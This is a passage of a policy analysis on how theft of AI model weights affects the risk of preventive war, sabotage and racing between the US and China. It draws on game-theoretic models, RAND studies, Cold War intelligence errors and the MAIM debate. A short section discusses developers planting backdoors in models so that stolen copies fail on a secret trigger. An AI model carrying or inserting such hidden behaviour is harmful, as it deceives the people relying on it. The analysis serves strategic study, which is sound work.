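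The low thresholds also depend on the assumption that, in the later peace, the state that has grown stronger gets everything both sides save by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the weakened state keeps those savings. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), a model of how new weapons spread between rivals, makes the same assumption as Powell. If war would cost each side 0.1 a year, the threshold under Bas and Coe's condition is 24.4 points instead of 4.4. The actual threshold is presumably somewhere in between, depending on how hard the stronger state would press its advantage.

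All these versions assume that both governments know the numbers, that the shift is permanent and that only war can stop it.

### The laggard's motive and the leader's

Theft can weaken one government's motive for a preventive attack and strengthen the other's. The simplest argument that theft is stabilizing rests on the first effect. Suppose China has 40% of the power, and an American breakthrough will cut that to 25% within a year. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1, China fights if it expects to lose more than 7.8 percentage points, so it would attack to prevent this 15-point loss. If China expects to steal the new model quickly and end the year at 35%, it expects to lose only 5 points and has no reason to attack.

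Suppose that no theft takes place for years and the United States gets used to having 75% of the power. It then learns that China is about to obtain the best American model and that the US share will drop to 65%. A loss of 3.9 points would be enough to make the United States fight, and this loss is 10 points.

| Situation | Who expects to lose power | Expected loss | Loss needed for war |
|---|---|---|---|
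| Breakthrough without theft | China, from 40% | 15 points | 7.8 points |
| Breakthrough followed quickly by theft | China, from 40% | 5 points | 7.8 points |
| Sudden theft after a long lead | United States, from 75% | 10 points | 3.9 points |
| Small thefts every year | United States, from 63% | 3 points | 5.2 points |

The stronger state has the lower threshold for preventive war because its rival has less to offer it. A state that could win 75% of the prize by fighting gains little from getting all of it for one year, whereas a state that could win only 40% gains a lot.

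Regular theft is the safest case for both sides. In the last row, American research gains 3 points each year and Chinese theft cancels the gain, so neither government faces a large sudden loss. A long period of good security that ends in one very large theft is much worse, at least for keeping the victim from starting a war. American security could produce this pattern if it became good enough to stop most thefts but not the most important one.

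The shares are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption about the later peace. If the weakened state kept the savings from avoiding war, every threshold would rise by 20 points and none of the situations would lead to war. Comparisons among the four situations are more reliable than any single row of the table.

### When both sides will soon have the weapon

In Bas and Coe's model, a state does not know when its rival will get a new weapon, only how likely this is in each period. The weapon can spread through espionage, among other ways. Bas and Coe find that a state with a monopoly is more likely to attack when the loss it expects is large, likely and durable.

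In Bas and Coe's model, whether a government attacks depends heavily on how likely it thinks its rival is to get the technology. Suppose the United States has 75% of the power while it alone has advanced AI, and would have 50% if China had it too. Suppose also that each side would lose 0.1 a year from war. The United States then attacks only if it thinks China has more than about a 78% chance of getting the technology in the next year. If each side would lose half as much, a 22% chance is enough. Because governments in the model act on what they expect, a leader may attack to prevent a theft that would have failed.

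Bas and Coe's clearest example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading guns to Maori tribes on the northern coast. These tribes knew that the traders would soon reach others, and they attacked tribes further south that still had no muskets. By some estimates, the fighting over the next three decades cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe interpret the first attacks as preventive. But a tribe with muskets could fight one without them at very little risk to itself, while the United States would face far greater risks in a war with China.

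In the model, no further war occurs once both sides have the weapon, because neither expects another shift in power. Expected theft is therefore dangerous only while the leader still has a monopoly.

Theft can also be harmless if a monopoly never forms. Suppose neither country has advanced AI yet and America has 60% of the power. Its share would be 75% if only America had the technology, 45% if only China did, and 60% if both did. This year America has a 50% chance of success and China has a 10% chance. Without theft, America can expect to gain 6 points. If China could steal any American breakthrough immediately, the expected shift would be less than one point, and China would have hardly any reason to attack the American project in advance.

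The speed of theft therefore affects the two motives differently. Instant theft removes both. Theft that is nearly certain but takes a year somewhat reassures China, while America spends that year with a valuable monopoly it expects to lose.

Bas and Coe also find that a state may attack before anyone has the new weapon, partly because it expects that whichever state gets it first will attack to protect its monopoly. The expectation of theft is supposed to remove China's motive to sabotage the American project before it succeeds, but it could give China a new one if Chinese leaders thought that America would bomb their data centres to stop them from using stolen weights.

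Bas and Coe's example of a war before either side has the weapon is the Six-Day War of 1967, the standard case of preemption. Some recent historians argue that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear programme, which was well ahead of Egypt's, but others dispute this. After Israel had the bomb, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt to keep its monopoly, and Bas and Coe point out that Egypt had little prospect of getting a bomb. This suggests that a leading state whose weights were secure might not worry much about its rival, although the rival would be worried.

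Two assumptions make Bas and Coe's model a poor fit for AI. It assumes that neither side controls the chance of the weapon spreading, but a leader that fears theft can improve its security, which takes far fewer resources than a war. The main version also includes only one new weapon, whereas a stolen AI model soon goes out of date. Bas and Coe show that their main results hold if new weapons keep arriving. Still, a leader with a better model due in four months would have less to gain from attacking the thief than one that expected to lose its advantage for good.

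### Whether there is time to stop a thief

A preventive attack has to come before the shift in power, and copying a model's weights may take less time than deciding whether to attack. Bas and Coe assume that once the rival has the weapon it is too late to act. In a footnote they discuss a possible exception, the interval between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and a usable Soviet arsenal. The Soviets saw the danger and delayed the test until they had enough material for more bombs. A careful thief could similarly keep a stolen model secret until it was running in so many places that an attack would achieve little.

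A thief needs time to put stolen AI weights to use, which gives the victim a similar interval in which to act. If China needs three months and American investigators notice the theft after two weeks, Washington has two and a half months to act, but if they take four months to notice, the interval has already passed. Often the victim will learn too late or remain unsure that anything happened.

The longer a thief needs to make full use of a stolen model, the more time the victim has to attack, but the less reason it has to do so. Suppose a theft will eventually make the United States lose 10 points of power. If the loss comes within a year, it is well above America's 3.9-point threshold for attacking. If Chinese companies and armed forces need five years to make full use of the model, the loss is 2 points a year and America does better to accept it. The danger is greatest when the victim discovers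 the theft early and the model will change the balance of power within months. The most obvious example of such a model is an AI that automates AI research.

An attack could destroy the chips needed to run the stolen weights, but it could not recover the weights, because the thief can keep copies anywhere. China has fewer chips than America, so losing a large data centre would hurt it more, except in tasks that need only a few chips. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

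Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model because they expect the motives to be the same as for full-scale war. A limited attack does less damage, but the attacker may have to repeat it, and it might gain little. Suppose sabotage delays a 10-point loss by two years. At a discount factor of 0.9, that saves America 0.19, or about a fifth of one year's prize. If America would otherwise hold 75% of the prize indefinitely, its future is worth 7.5. A risk of about 2.5% of a nuclear war that destroyed that future would cancel the gain, before counting the cost of the attack or any milder retaliation. Covert sabotage with almost no risk of escalation could still be worthwhile, and so could an attack that prevented a much larger loss.

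A leading state watching a rival develop a weapon also has a reason to wait. In Bas and Coe's account, it can put off war until the rival is close to success, although it may misjudge and wait too long, as the Americans who considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1945–50 perhaps did. Theft offers fewer warning signs than a weapons programme. If the chance of a successful theft looks about the same every month, no later month is a better time to attack. A leading state that intended to attack would have to do so early, perhaps before any theft, by hitting the data centres that might one day run a stolen model. That would be very hard to justify to allies or to its own public.

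### RAND's estimate of the danger

The most direct study of this question for AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios where fear of losing power might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but judged that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

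Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version of the study:

- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well each kind of preventive action would work
- what each kind would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger

Theft can make a shift in power smaller or more sudden. It also makes a preventive attack less effective, since bombs cannot delete every copy of a file. Attacking a nuclear power remains very dangerous whether or not it stole its model, but a proven theft might convince American leaders that China was preparing for conflict.

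The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the overall finding of the May 2025 working paper but words it slightly differently. The working paper says that preventive *war* is more likely in defence of a monopoly, while the final version says this of preventive *attacks*. The final version's framework also covers "pressures for preventive military action" rather than the risks of preventive war. This is a useful correction, because a state can bomb a data centre without starting a war. However, the study describes only the probability of war as low in absolute terms, so it offers less reassurance about limited strikes.

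Burdette and Demelash think a leader protecting its monopoly is more likely to attack than a laggard is. If they are right, the claim that theft stabilizes is weaker, because expected theft mainly reassures the laggard and threatens the leader's monopoly. But their comparison covers every way of losing a monopoly, including a rival's own research. It also matters only if a monopoly exists, and regular theft might keep one from forming.

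The leader could plausibly be the more dangerous side because it has seen what its AI can do, while a laggard can only guess at the power of a system nobody has built. Bas and Coe make a similar point about weapons in general. Most new technologies have modest military effects, so states that know little about the next one have little reason to fight over it before it is built. Once someone has built it, everyone can see what it does.

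According to the passages Clark quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Clark adds that slow diffusion of AI through a country's own economy and armed forces would lower the risk. Slow diffusion of this kind gives the other side time to catch up. Bas and Coe use "diffusion" differently, for a weapon's spread to a rival, which threatens the leader if it happens fast.

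A set of RAND exercises gives some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants don't bear the consequences of their recommendations, however, and real officials facing nuclear retaliation might be more careful. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that leaders who don't understand AGI may fear it more but may also hesitate to take great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

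Other writers think war is more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of the range of opinion and the proponents of MAIM at the high end. There are no past AGI races from which to calculate the odds. These views differ because they make different assumptions about how decisive AI will be.

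### Making an attack less attractive

One way to reduce the risk is to make an attack less useful. The RAND study, as Clark quotes it, proposes dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could halt AGI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that America make its AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it.

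Concentrating an AI project makes its model weights easier to protect from theft, but Katzke and Futerman consider concentrated projects vulnerable to a single strike. A leader that disperses its data centres may therefore survive an attack better but give spies more ways in. According to the argument that theft is stabilizing, though, easier theft would also give the rival less reason to attack.

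Another approach is to address the commitment problem itself. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public pledges are weak because they have to remain believable after America has become far stronger, when breaking them might bring enormous gains and a different president may be in office. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about measures that would change America's incentives or remove its option of destroying a rival's sovereignty, but some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

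Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get one and whether it would use it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to keep China from attacking, and it might not have to last long if China expected to catch up. Their argument does not rely on theft, but a government that counted on stealing American models would have one more reason to see the American advantage as temporary.

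The leader would be harder to reassure after a theft. In Fearon's model, the rising state can try to prevent a war by making concessions before its power grows, or by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. China could not easily do either with a stolen model. If it offered to limit its use of the weights, it would be admitting that it had them, and Washington could not verify that China had deleted every copy.

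## What secret theft does to each side's estimate of the other

In the main models of preventive war, both governments know how strong each side is and how strong it will soon be. A secret theft leaves at least one of them mistaken about this. If a theft cuts the American lead from nine months to one and nobody in America notices, Washington will bargain, plan and threaten as though it still had a nine-month lead.

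### Who knows what

China normally knows whether it has stolen a model, but America often does not. America can also suspect a theft that never happened, or discover a real one and keep quiet about it.

| What has happened | What China believes | What America believes | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undetected theft | The gap is small | The gap is large | America demands too much |
| No theft, but America suspects one | The gap is large | The gap may be small | America prepares for a threat that doesn't exist |
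| A theft that America has secretly detected | America still thinks the gap is large | The gap is small | China counts on a surprise it has lost |
| An undetected theft of a flawed copy | The gap is small | The gap is large | China relies on a model that may fail |

If America doesn't know that China has stolen a model, it may overestimate its chance of winning a war, and ordinary bargaining can then lead to one. Suppose America thinks it has a 75% chance of winning a limited war, while China knows that the stolen model has cut this to 60%. Each side's losses from fighting would equal 5% of the value of whatever is in dispute. America then expects China to settle for anything above 20%, but China will fight rather than accept less than 35%. An offer of 25% would seem generous to America, but China would prefer war.

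China could correct the American estimate by revealing the theft, but it would probably lose its access to later models. America might also think China was bluffing, since China would gain from claiming a theft even if it had stolen nothing. Demonstrating the model's abilities and crediting Chinese researchers would be more convincing, but China would lose any element of surprise. A denial would be no more reliable than a claim of theft, because a guilty government would also deny it.

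Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Intruders who copied a model might also have left malicious code in American networks. Washington would then overestimate its own strength as well as underestimate China's.

The thief's government may also keep the theft secret from some of its own officials. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the blog AI Prospects, observes that planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government understand uncertainty differently. If a Chinese spy service told only a few people about a theft, Chinese generals could remain convinced that they were nine months behind, and the theft would not calm the people who might recommend an attack.

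### Planning for the worst

A government that cannot see what its rival has may assume the worst. American intelligence did this twice in the 1950s, first with Soviet bombers and then with missiles.

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and spectators thought they had seen at least 20. Since some aircraft are always out of service, analysts reasoned that the Soviets might have as many as 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The "bomber gap" lasted until about 1958, when analysts corrected their estimates of Soviet production using photographs from U-2 spy planes and other evidence. In 1957, they had estimated that the Soviets would have 250–450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959; in 1958, they lowered that estimate to 100–150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower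 to Goodpaster*.

By then Americans were worrying about a "missile gap". The Soviets had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In December 1957, American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but they had only four by then.

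| Soviet weapon | American estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800, projected in 1955–57 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers | 850 by 1959, projected in 1954 | About 70 |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 | Up to 500, projected in December 1957 | 4 |

Most of these figures come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, which attributes the errors to a lack of information and a deliberate preference for pessimistic assumptions. Analysts believed that underestimating the Soviets could lead to defeat, while overestimating them would only mean building more defenses than necessary. They hardly considered that the extra defenses might provoke a Soviet build-up.

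Satellite photographs were the main evidence that ended the belief in a missile gap in 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives that September's revised estimate of 10–25 ICBM launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. According to a later estimate, also published by the State Department, the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

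The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the surge in Soviet missile and space achievements caused the panic and that bad estimates contributed to it. Garthoff notes that American analysts also erred in the other direction in the 1950s, underestimating the Soviet medium bomber force and Soviet uranium production.

Secret weight theft would at first lead the victim to underestimate its rival, because the victim would not know that the rival had improved. A single discovery could then lead the victim to overestimate it. If investigators found that Chinese agents had copied one model two years earlier, American planners might assume that China had every model since, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. Satellite photographs of data centres put some limit on estimates of how many copies of a model China could run, but they cannot show which model it is running. The mistaken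 American belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, and a mistaken belief about stolen weights could last longer.

### Attacking on suspicion

Worst-case planning in the 1950s led to a bigger American arsenal, but a government that fears a hidden build-up might attack instead. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, which a rival can try to deter. The threat of war is enough to prevent a build-up that the rival can see clearly, so peace holds. But when the rival can't see clearly, the state may be tempted to finish the build-up in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

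A simple example shows the logic. Suppose China is considering a secret programme to steal American models and turn them into military power. Success would cost America 10, in some unit of value, and an attack that prevented it would cost America 4. America then gains by attacking if it thinks the programme is more than 40% likely to exist. In general, attacking on suspicion pays if

suspicion > cost of attacking ÷ loss prevented.

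If the attack costs more than the loss it prevents, no amount of suspicion is enough.

China must also expect to gain from starting the programme. Suppose China gives up 1 unit of value to run it, gains 10 if it succeeds, and loses 6 if America attacks. If America would attack only after detecting the programme, China is better off trying, on average, as long as the chance of detection is below about 56%. Above that, China doesn't start the programme, and America has no reason to attack.

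Below 56%, neither government can settle on a fixed policy. China would drop the programme if America always attacked on suspicion, because it would gain nothing from it, and America would then have nothing to attack. But if America never attacked, China would always go ahead. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and America sometimes attacks when China has done nothing.

The less an attack would harm the attacker, the more likely it is to hit an innocent state. If the harm to America is 4, America is willing to attack when it thinks there is a 60% chance that China is innocent. If the harm is 2, it is willing to attack even when that chance is almost 80%. Debs and Monteiro find the same in their full model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors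 found no active nuclear programme.

This is worrying for AI because theft is hard to detect. The danger of fighting a nuclear power should keep states from starting a full-scale war on suspicion alone, but covert sabotage is much less dangerous, so a state needs little suspicion to justify it. However, sabotage is less useful against a thief that already has copies of the weights, so a state would need stronger suspicion to justify it in that case.

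*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to expect less war than such models predict. When states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, the commitment problem still causes some wars, but fewer. A government unsure whether it is declining has less reason to fight before it is too late. Suspected theft would create this uncertainty about how the overall balance will change, as well as the uncertainty in Debs and Monteiro's model about whether a particular threat exists.

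### When more knowledge makes a race riskier

Even if hidden capabilities tempt states to attack, knowing a rival's capability sometimes increases the danger in a race to build a dangerous technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model but allows for luck. It compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each also knows its rival's, as might happen if espionage made secrets impossible to keep.

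Learning a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful, depending on the gap between them. A state that discovers it is far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, and one that discovers it is far behind may stop skipping them. But two states that discover they are nearly level will both cut their precautions to get ahead.

Suppose that the state with the higher score always wins, and that a state knows its own capability but not its rival's, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some upper limit. The state then chooses a safety level equal to capability ÷ (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8.

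| What the leader and its rival know | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both know the rival is at 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Both know the rival is at 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both know the rival is at 1.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In each of Emery-Xu and colleagues' scenarios, both states have the same kind of knowledge, but a secret theft informs only the thief. Suppose China secretly raises its capability from 0.5 to 1.1 through theft and can predict what America will do. America suspects nothing and keeps its safety level at 0.8, for a score of 0.4. China can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.7, so it wins the race with about a 30% chance of disaster. The chance would have been 80% if both governments had known about the theft, so in this example secrecy makes America lose the race but greatly reduces the risk of disaster.

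Whether open or private knowledge is safer depends on how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. When luck matters more, two states that know they are close have less reason to sacrifice safety for a tiny advantage. Open knowledge is then safer, because it mainly stops states that are hopelessly behind from taking risks. In one set of their calculations, with enmity at 0.9, open and private knowledge are equally dangerous when a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. If small leads count for more than that, open knowledge is riskier.

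A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. If AI follows the same course, stealing a model to learn how good it is would tend to calm the race early on and make it more dangerous near the end.

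Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical cases. After Sputnik showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, Washington sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the Americans were level or ahead, but they built more missiles because they believed they were behind. By 1961 they had 40 ICBMs to the Soviets' four, and by 1965 they had more than a thousand. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme well enough to build six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but they are too few and too different to test it.

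*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests another way that a secret theft could mislead the leader. In its model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A leader that thought the laggard was still behind would therefore expect it to hold back. If the laggard had secretly caught up through theft, it might use the technology before the leader had prepared for the consequences.

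### The ambiguous years before AGI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps warns about states' uncertainty over one another's intentions and red lines, as well as their capabilities, during the long approach to AGI. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms for defence, its rival cannot tell that the purpose is defensive, and both end up less safe. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because most progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. Inspectors can count missiles, but a developer can copy code, conceal it or show only part of it.

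Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly, if governments and rival companies can follow progress through published tests and the scale of training runs. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

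Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of the same collection, expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. But Brundage also thinks that speed is itself a danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that openness could make two nearly equal rivals more reckless in a decisive race. A fast race to AGI might fit that description.

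A state that steals a rival's model weights can judge the model's abilities with less uncertainty. Published scores cover only the tests whose results the developer was willing to release. With the weights of an American model, Chinese scientists could run any test they liked, including tests of whether it could help to find submarines or break into military networks. If Chinese leaders feared that America was close to being able to disarm them, the results might show that they were wrong, or might equally confirm their fears.

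The victim doesn't gain this clarity, and even the thief learns about only some of the things that worry Kreps. The thief can learn from the weights what one model can do, but not what Washington intends to do with it or what would provoke an American attack. The thief could also become overconfident if it assumes that the best model it has seen is the best that exists.

### A copy the thief cannot trust

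The thief may also worry that the developer tampered with the copy. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers) might never show up in ordinary tests, so a copy that passed them all could still fail in a war.

Suppose China has a 40% chance of winning a limited conflict without the stolen model. A sound copy would raise the chance to 55%, and one that fails at a critical moment would lower it to 20%. China should use the copy only if it is more than about 57% sure that the copy is sound. If it starts out 80% sure, it will use the copy. An American hint about backdoors that lowered its confidence to 50% would stop it from doing so, even if the hint was false.

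A hint that America has doctored its models is easy to make, so China might dismiss it as a bluff. America could prove the claim by revealing a backdoor, but China would then know what to look for. American officials could also give the hint before any theft, so they would not need to know whether one had happened. But the hint might make allies and customers wonder whether their own American models had been doctored.

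Doubt of this kind would discourage military use of a stolen model more than research use. If the model writes bad code for an experiment, a Chinese engineer has a chance to notice and fix it, but a failure in an air defence system may be impossible to undo. China could therefore still use a suspect model to speed up its AI research, the use that people worried about an intelligence explosion fear most.

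A thief that distrusts its copy might be more careful in a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race between states that do not know even their own capability, and find that it is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows its own. A state that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners will help it win. This result assumes that neither state knows its own capability, whereas the developer of a stolen model would still know how good the original was.

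Backdoors could also make both sides overconfident. Chinese engineers might find and remove one and conclude that the copy was safe, unaware of a second. American planners might still be counting on the first, unaware that it was gone. Both governments would then enter a crisis believing that the stolen model gave them an advantage.

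## Incentives to strike first in a crisis and to race in peacetime

Expected theft can make a crisis safer while making peacetime development more hurried, or do the reverse. The danger in a crisis is that a spy who can copy a model can often damage it too. In peacetime, the pressure to race depends more on how much a country loses by coming second if it can steal from the leader.

### A ladder of sabotage

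Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone before it succeeded, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. A government that expected sabotage would have little to gain from an all-out bid for dominance.

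The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on the rival's project, then moves to covert measures such as spoiling a training run. The higher rungs are, in order, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts low gives its rival a chance to back down and may not need to climb further.

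Stealing a rival's model weights narrows the gap between the two countries, as sabotage does. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* therefore calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack". Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' models or stealing the best ones.

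Delaney argues that if security is weak enough for sabotage by cyberattack to work, a country that wants to stop its rival is less likely to resort to missiles. He therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach security level 5.

### Telling a thief from a saboteur

An intruder who wants to steal a model has to reach the machines that store the weights, read the file and get a copy out, while one who wants to damage it needs permission to change files. Someone who takes over an administrator's account can usually do both, so theft and sabotage may look identical until the intruder copies or changes files.

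Suppose American investigators find a Chinese intruder in a laboratory's network. Based on past cases, they think 80% of such intruders are there to steal and 20% are preparing sabotage. They then discover that this one could have altered the weights. If 90% of saboteurs and 50% of thieves have that ability, the chance of sabotage rises only to 31%. Officials would probably respond by tightening security in calm times, but during a standoff over Taiwan they might decide that an attack had begun.

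MAIM gives an intruder a third reason to be there. States have to watch each other's AI projects to know when to sabotage them, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to the "fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. The Americans and the Soviets tacitly allowed each other some spying during the Cold War, although botched missions sometimes nearly caused dangerous escalation. It is unclear whether either power today would tolerate spies inside its best laboratories.

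Hidden access also creates pressure to act early, because the victim might close it at any time. Suppose China could use its access to set American AI back by a year, and American defenders have a 20% chance each month of finding the intruder. If China waits three months, the access has only about a 51% chance of still working. Chinese leaders who think they will need to use it therefore have a reason to use it soon, much as a country with vulnerable bombers has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed.

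Expected theft may discourage sabotage in peacetime, because sabotage would probably expose the access China uses to steal American models and so end the supply. But it may do little in a crisis, since a government that expects war within days will care much less about next year's model.

### Whether going first would help

AI Frontiers describes how fear of sabotage could escalate. Each government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes that government is close to superintelligence. Each therefore considers attacking first and knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

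The comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article raises a good objection to this. Sabotaging a rival's AI project does not usually stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles the other side would use to retaliate, but damaging a data centre in Texas does not disable American hackers in Maryland. If China struck first, it would probably lose its own project in return, and the two countries would have given up any chance of leaving each other's projects alone.

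A first strike would help more if the target's hackers relied on the AI it damaged. Suppose each side has an 80% chance of sabotaging the other's project, and losing its best AI would cut that to 30%. A country that is sure an attack is coming could then reduce the risk to its own project from 80% to 40% by striking first, because its strike has an 80% chance of lowering the risk to 30% and a 20% chance of leaving it at 80%. The temptation to strike first should grow as cyberattacks come to depend on the strongest models. Stolen weights would not remove it, since an attack on a country's chips would leave it unable to run many copies of any model, including a stolen one.

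Mazarr objects more broadly that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, which made a first strike pointless, while MAIM relies on the constant threat of a first strike.

### Critics of MAIM and their answers

The earliest detailed criticism came from RAND. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They saw no obvious threshold at which to attack, and they did not expect intelligence on a rival's progress to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They expected each side to watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

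Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A country that halts its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage happened, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish before the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence. They argue that even if nobody had proposed MAIM, governments would misjudge each other and be tempted to attack, and would have no agreed warnings or inspections. Sabotage can also be useful without stopping a project, because it can push a developer toward less dangerous methods and the need to guard against it diverts resources from research.

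They name one activity worth deterring, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They think most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, leaving rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

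Their example shows that ambiguity can deter, but a blackout is much easier to recognize than recursive self-improvement by AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI will speed up AI research smoothly, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A fleet of AIs could also switch quickly from ordinary software work to improving AI. A rival that had stolen the weights would know how good the model was at research but not how many copies were doing it.

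Intelligence analysts can also overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In a scenario published by AI Frontiers, American analysts misread China's purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme as a sign of a sudden surge. Senior American officials came close to the opposite error in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with its R1 model. DeepSeek credited its success partly to better algorithms, which do not show up in counts of chips or data centres. Stolen weights or research files would have been a better guide. In this respect, theft would make a needless attack less likely, provided that the spies' reports reached the people deciding whether to strike.

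Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim might not know who had attacked it, particularly if AI could imitate another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur is. That is a reasonable account of deterrence before an attack, but after one, an American government that wrongly blamed China for Russian sabotage could start a conflict that neither country had planned.

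### How much damage sabotage does

Covert sabotage may be less effective than both sides of this debate tend to assume. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that developers watch a model closely as it trains and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to work on several kinds of hardware in many places, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

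If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it may have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers much more dangerous. Theft may help a laggard more than a small delay to the leader would. For example, stealing the leader's newest model might narrow the gap by six months, while a two-month delay would narrow it by only two.

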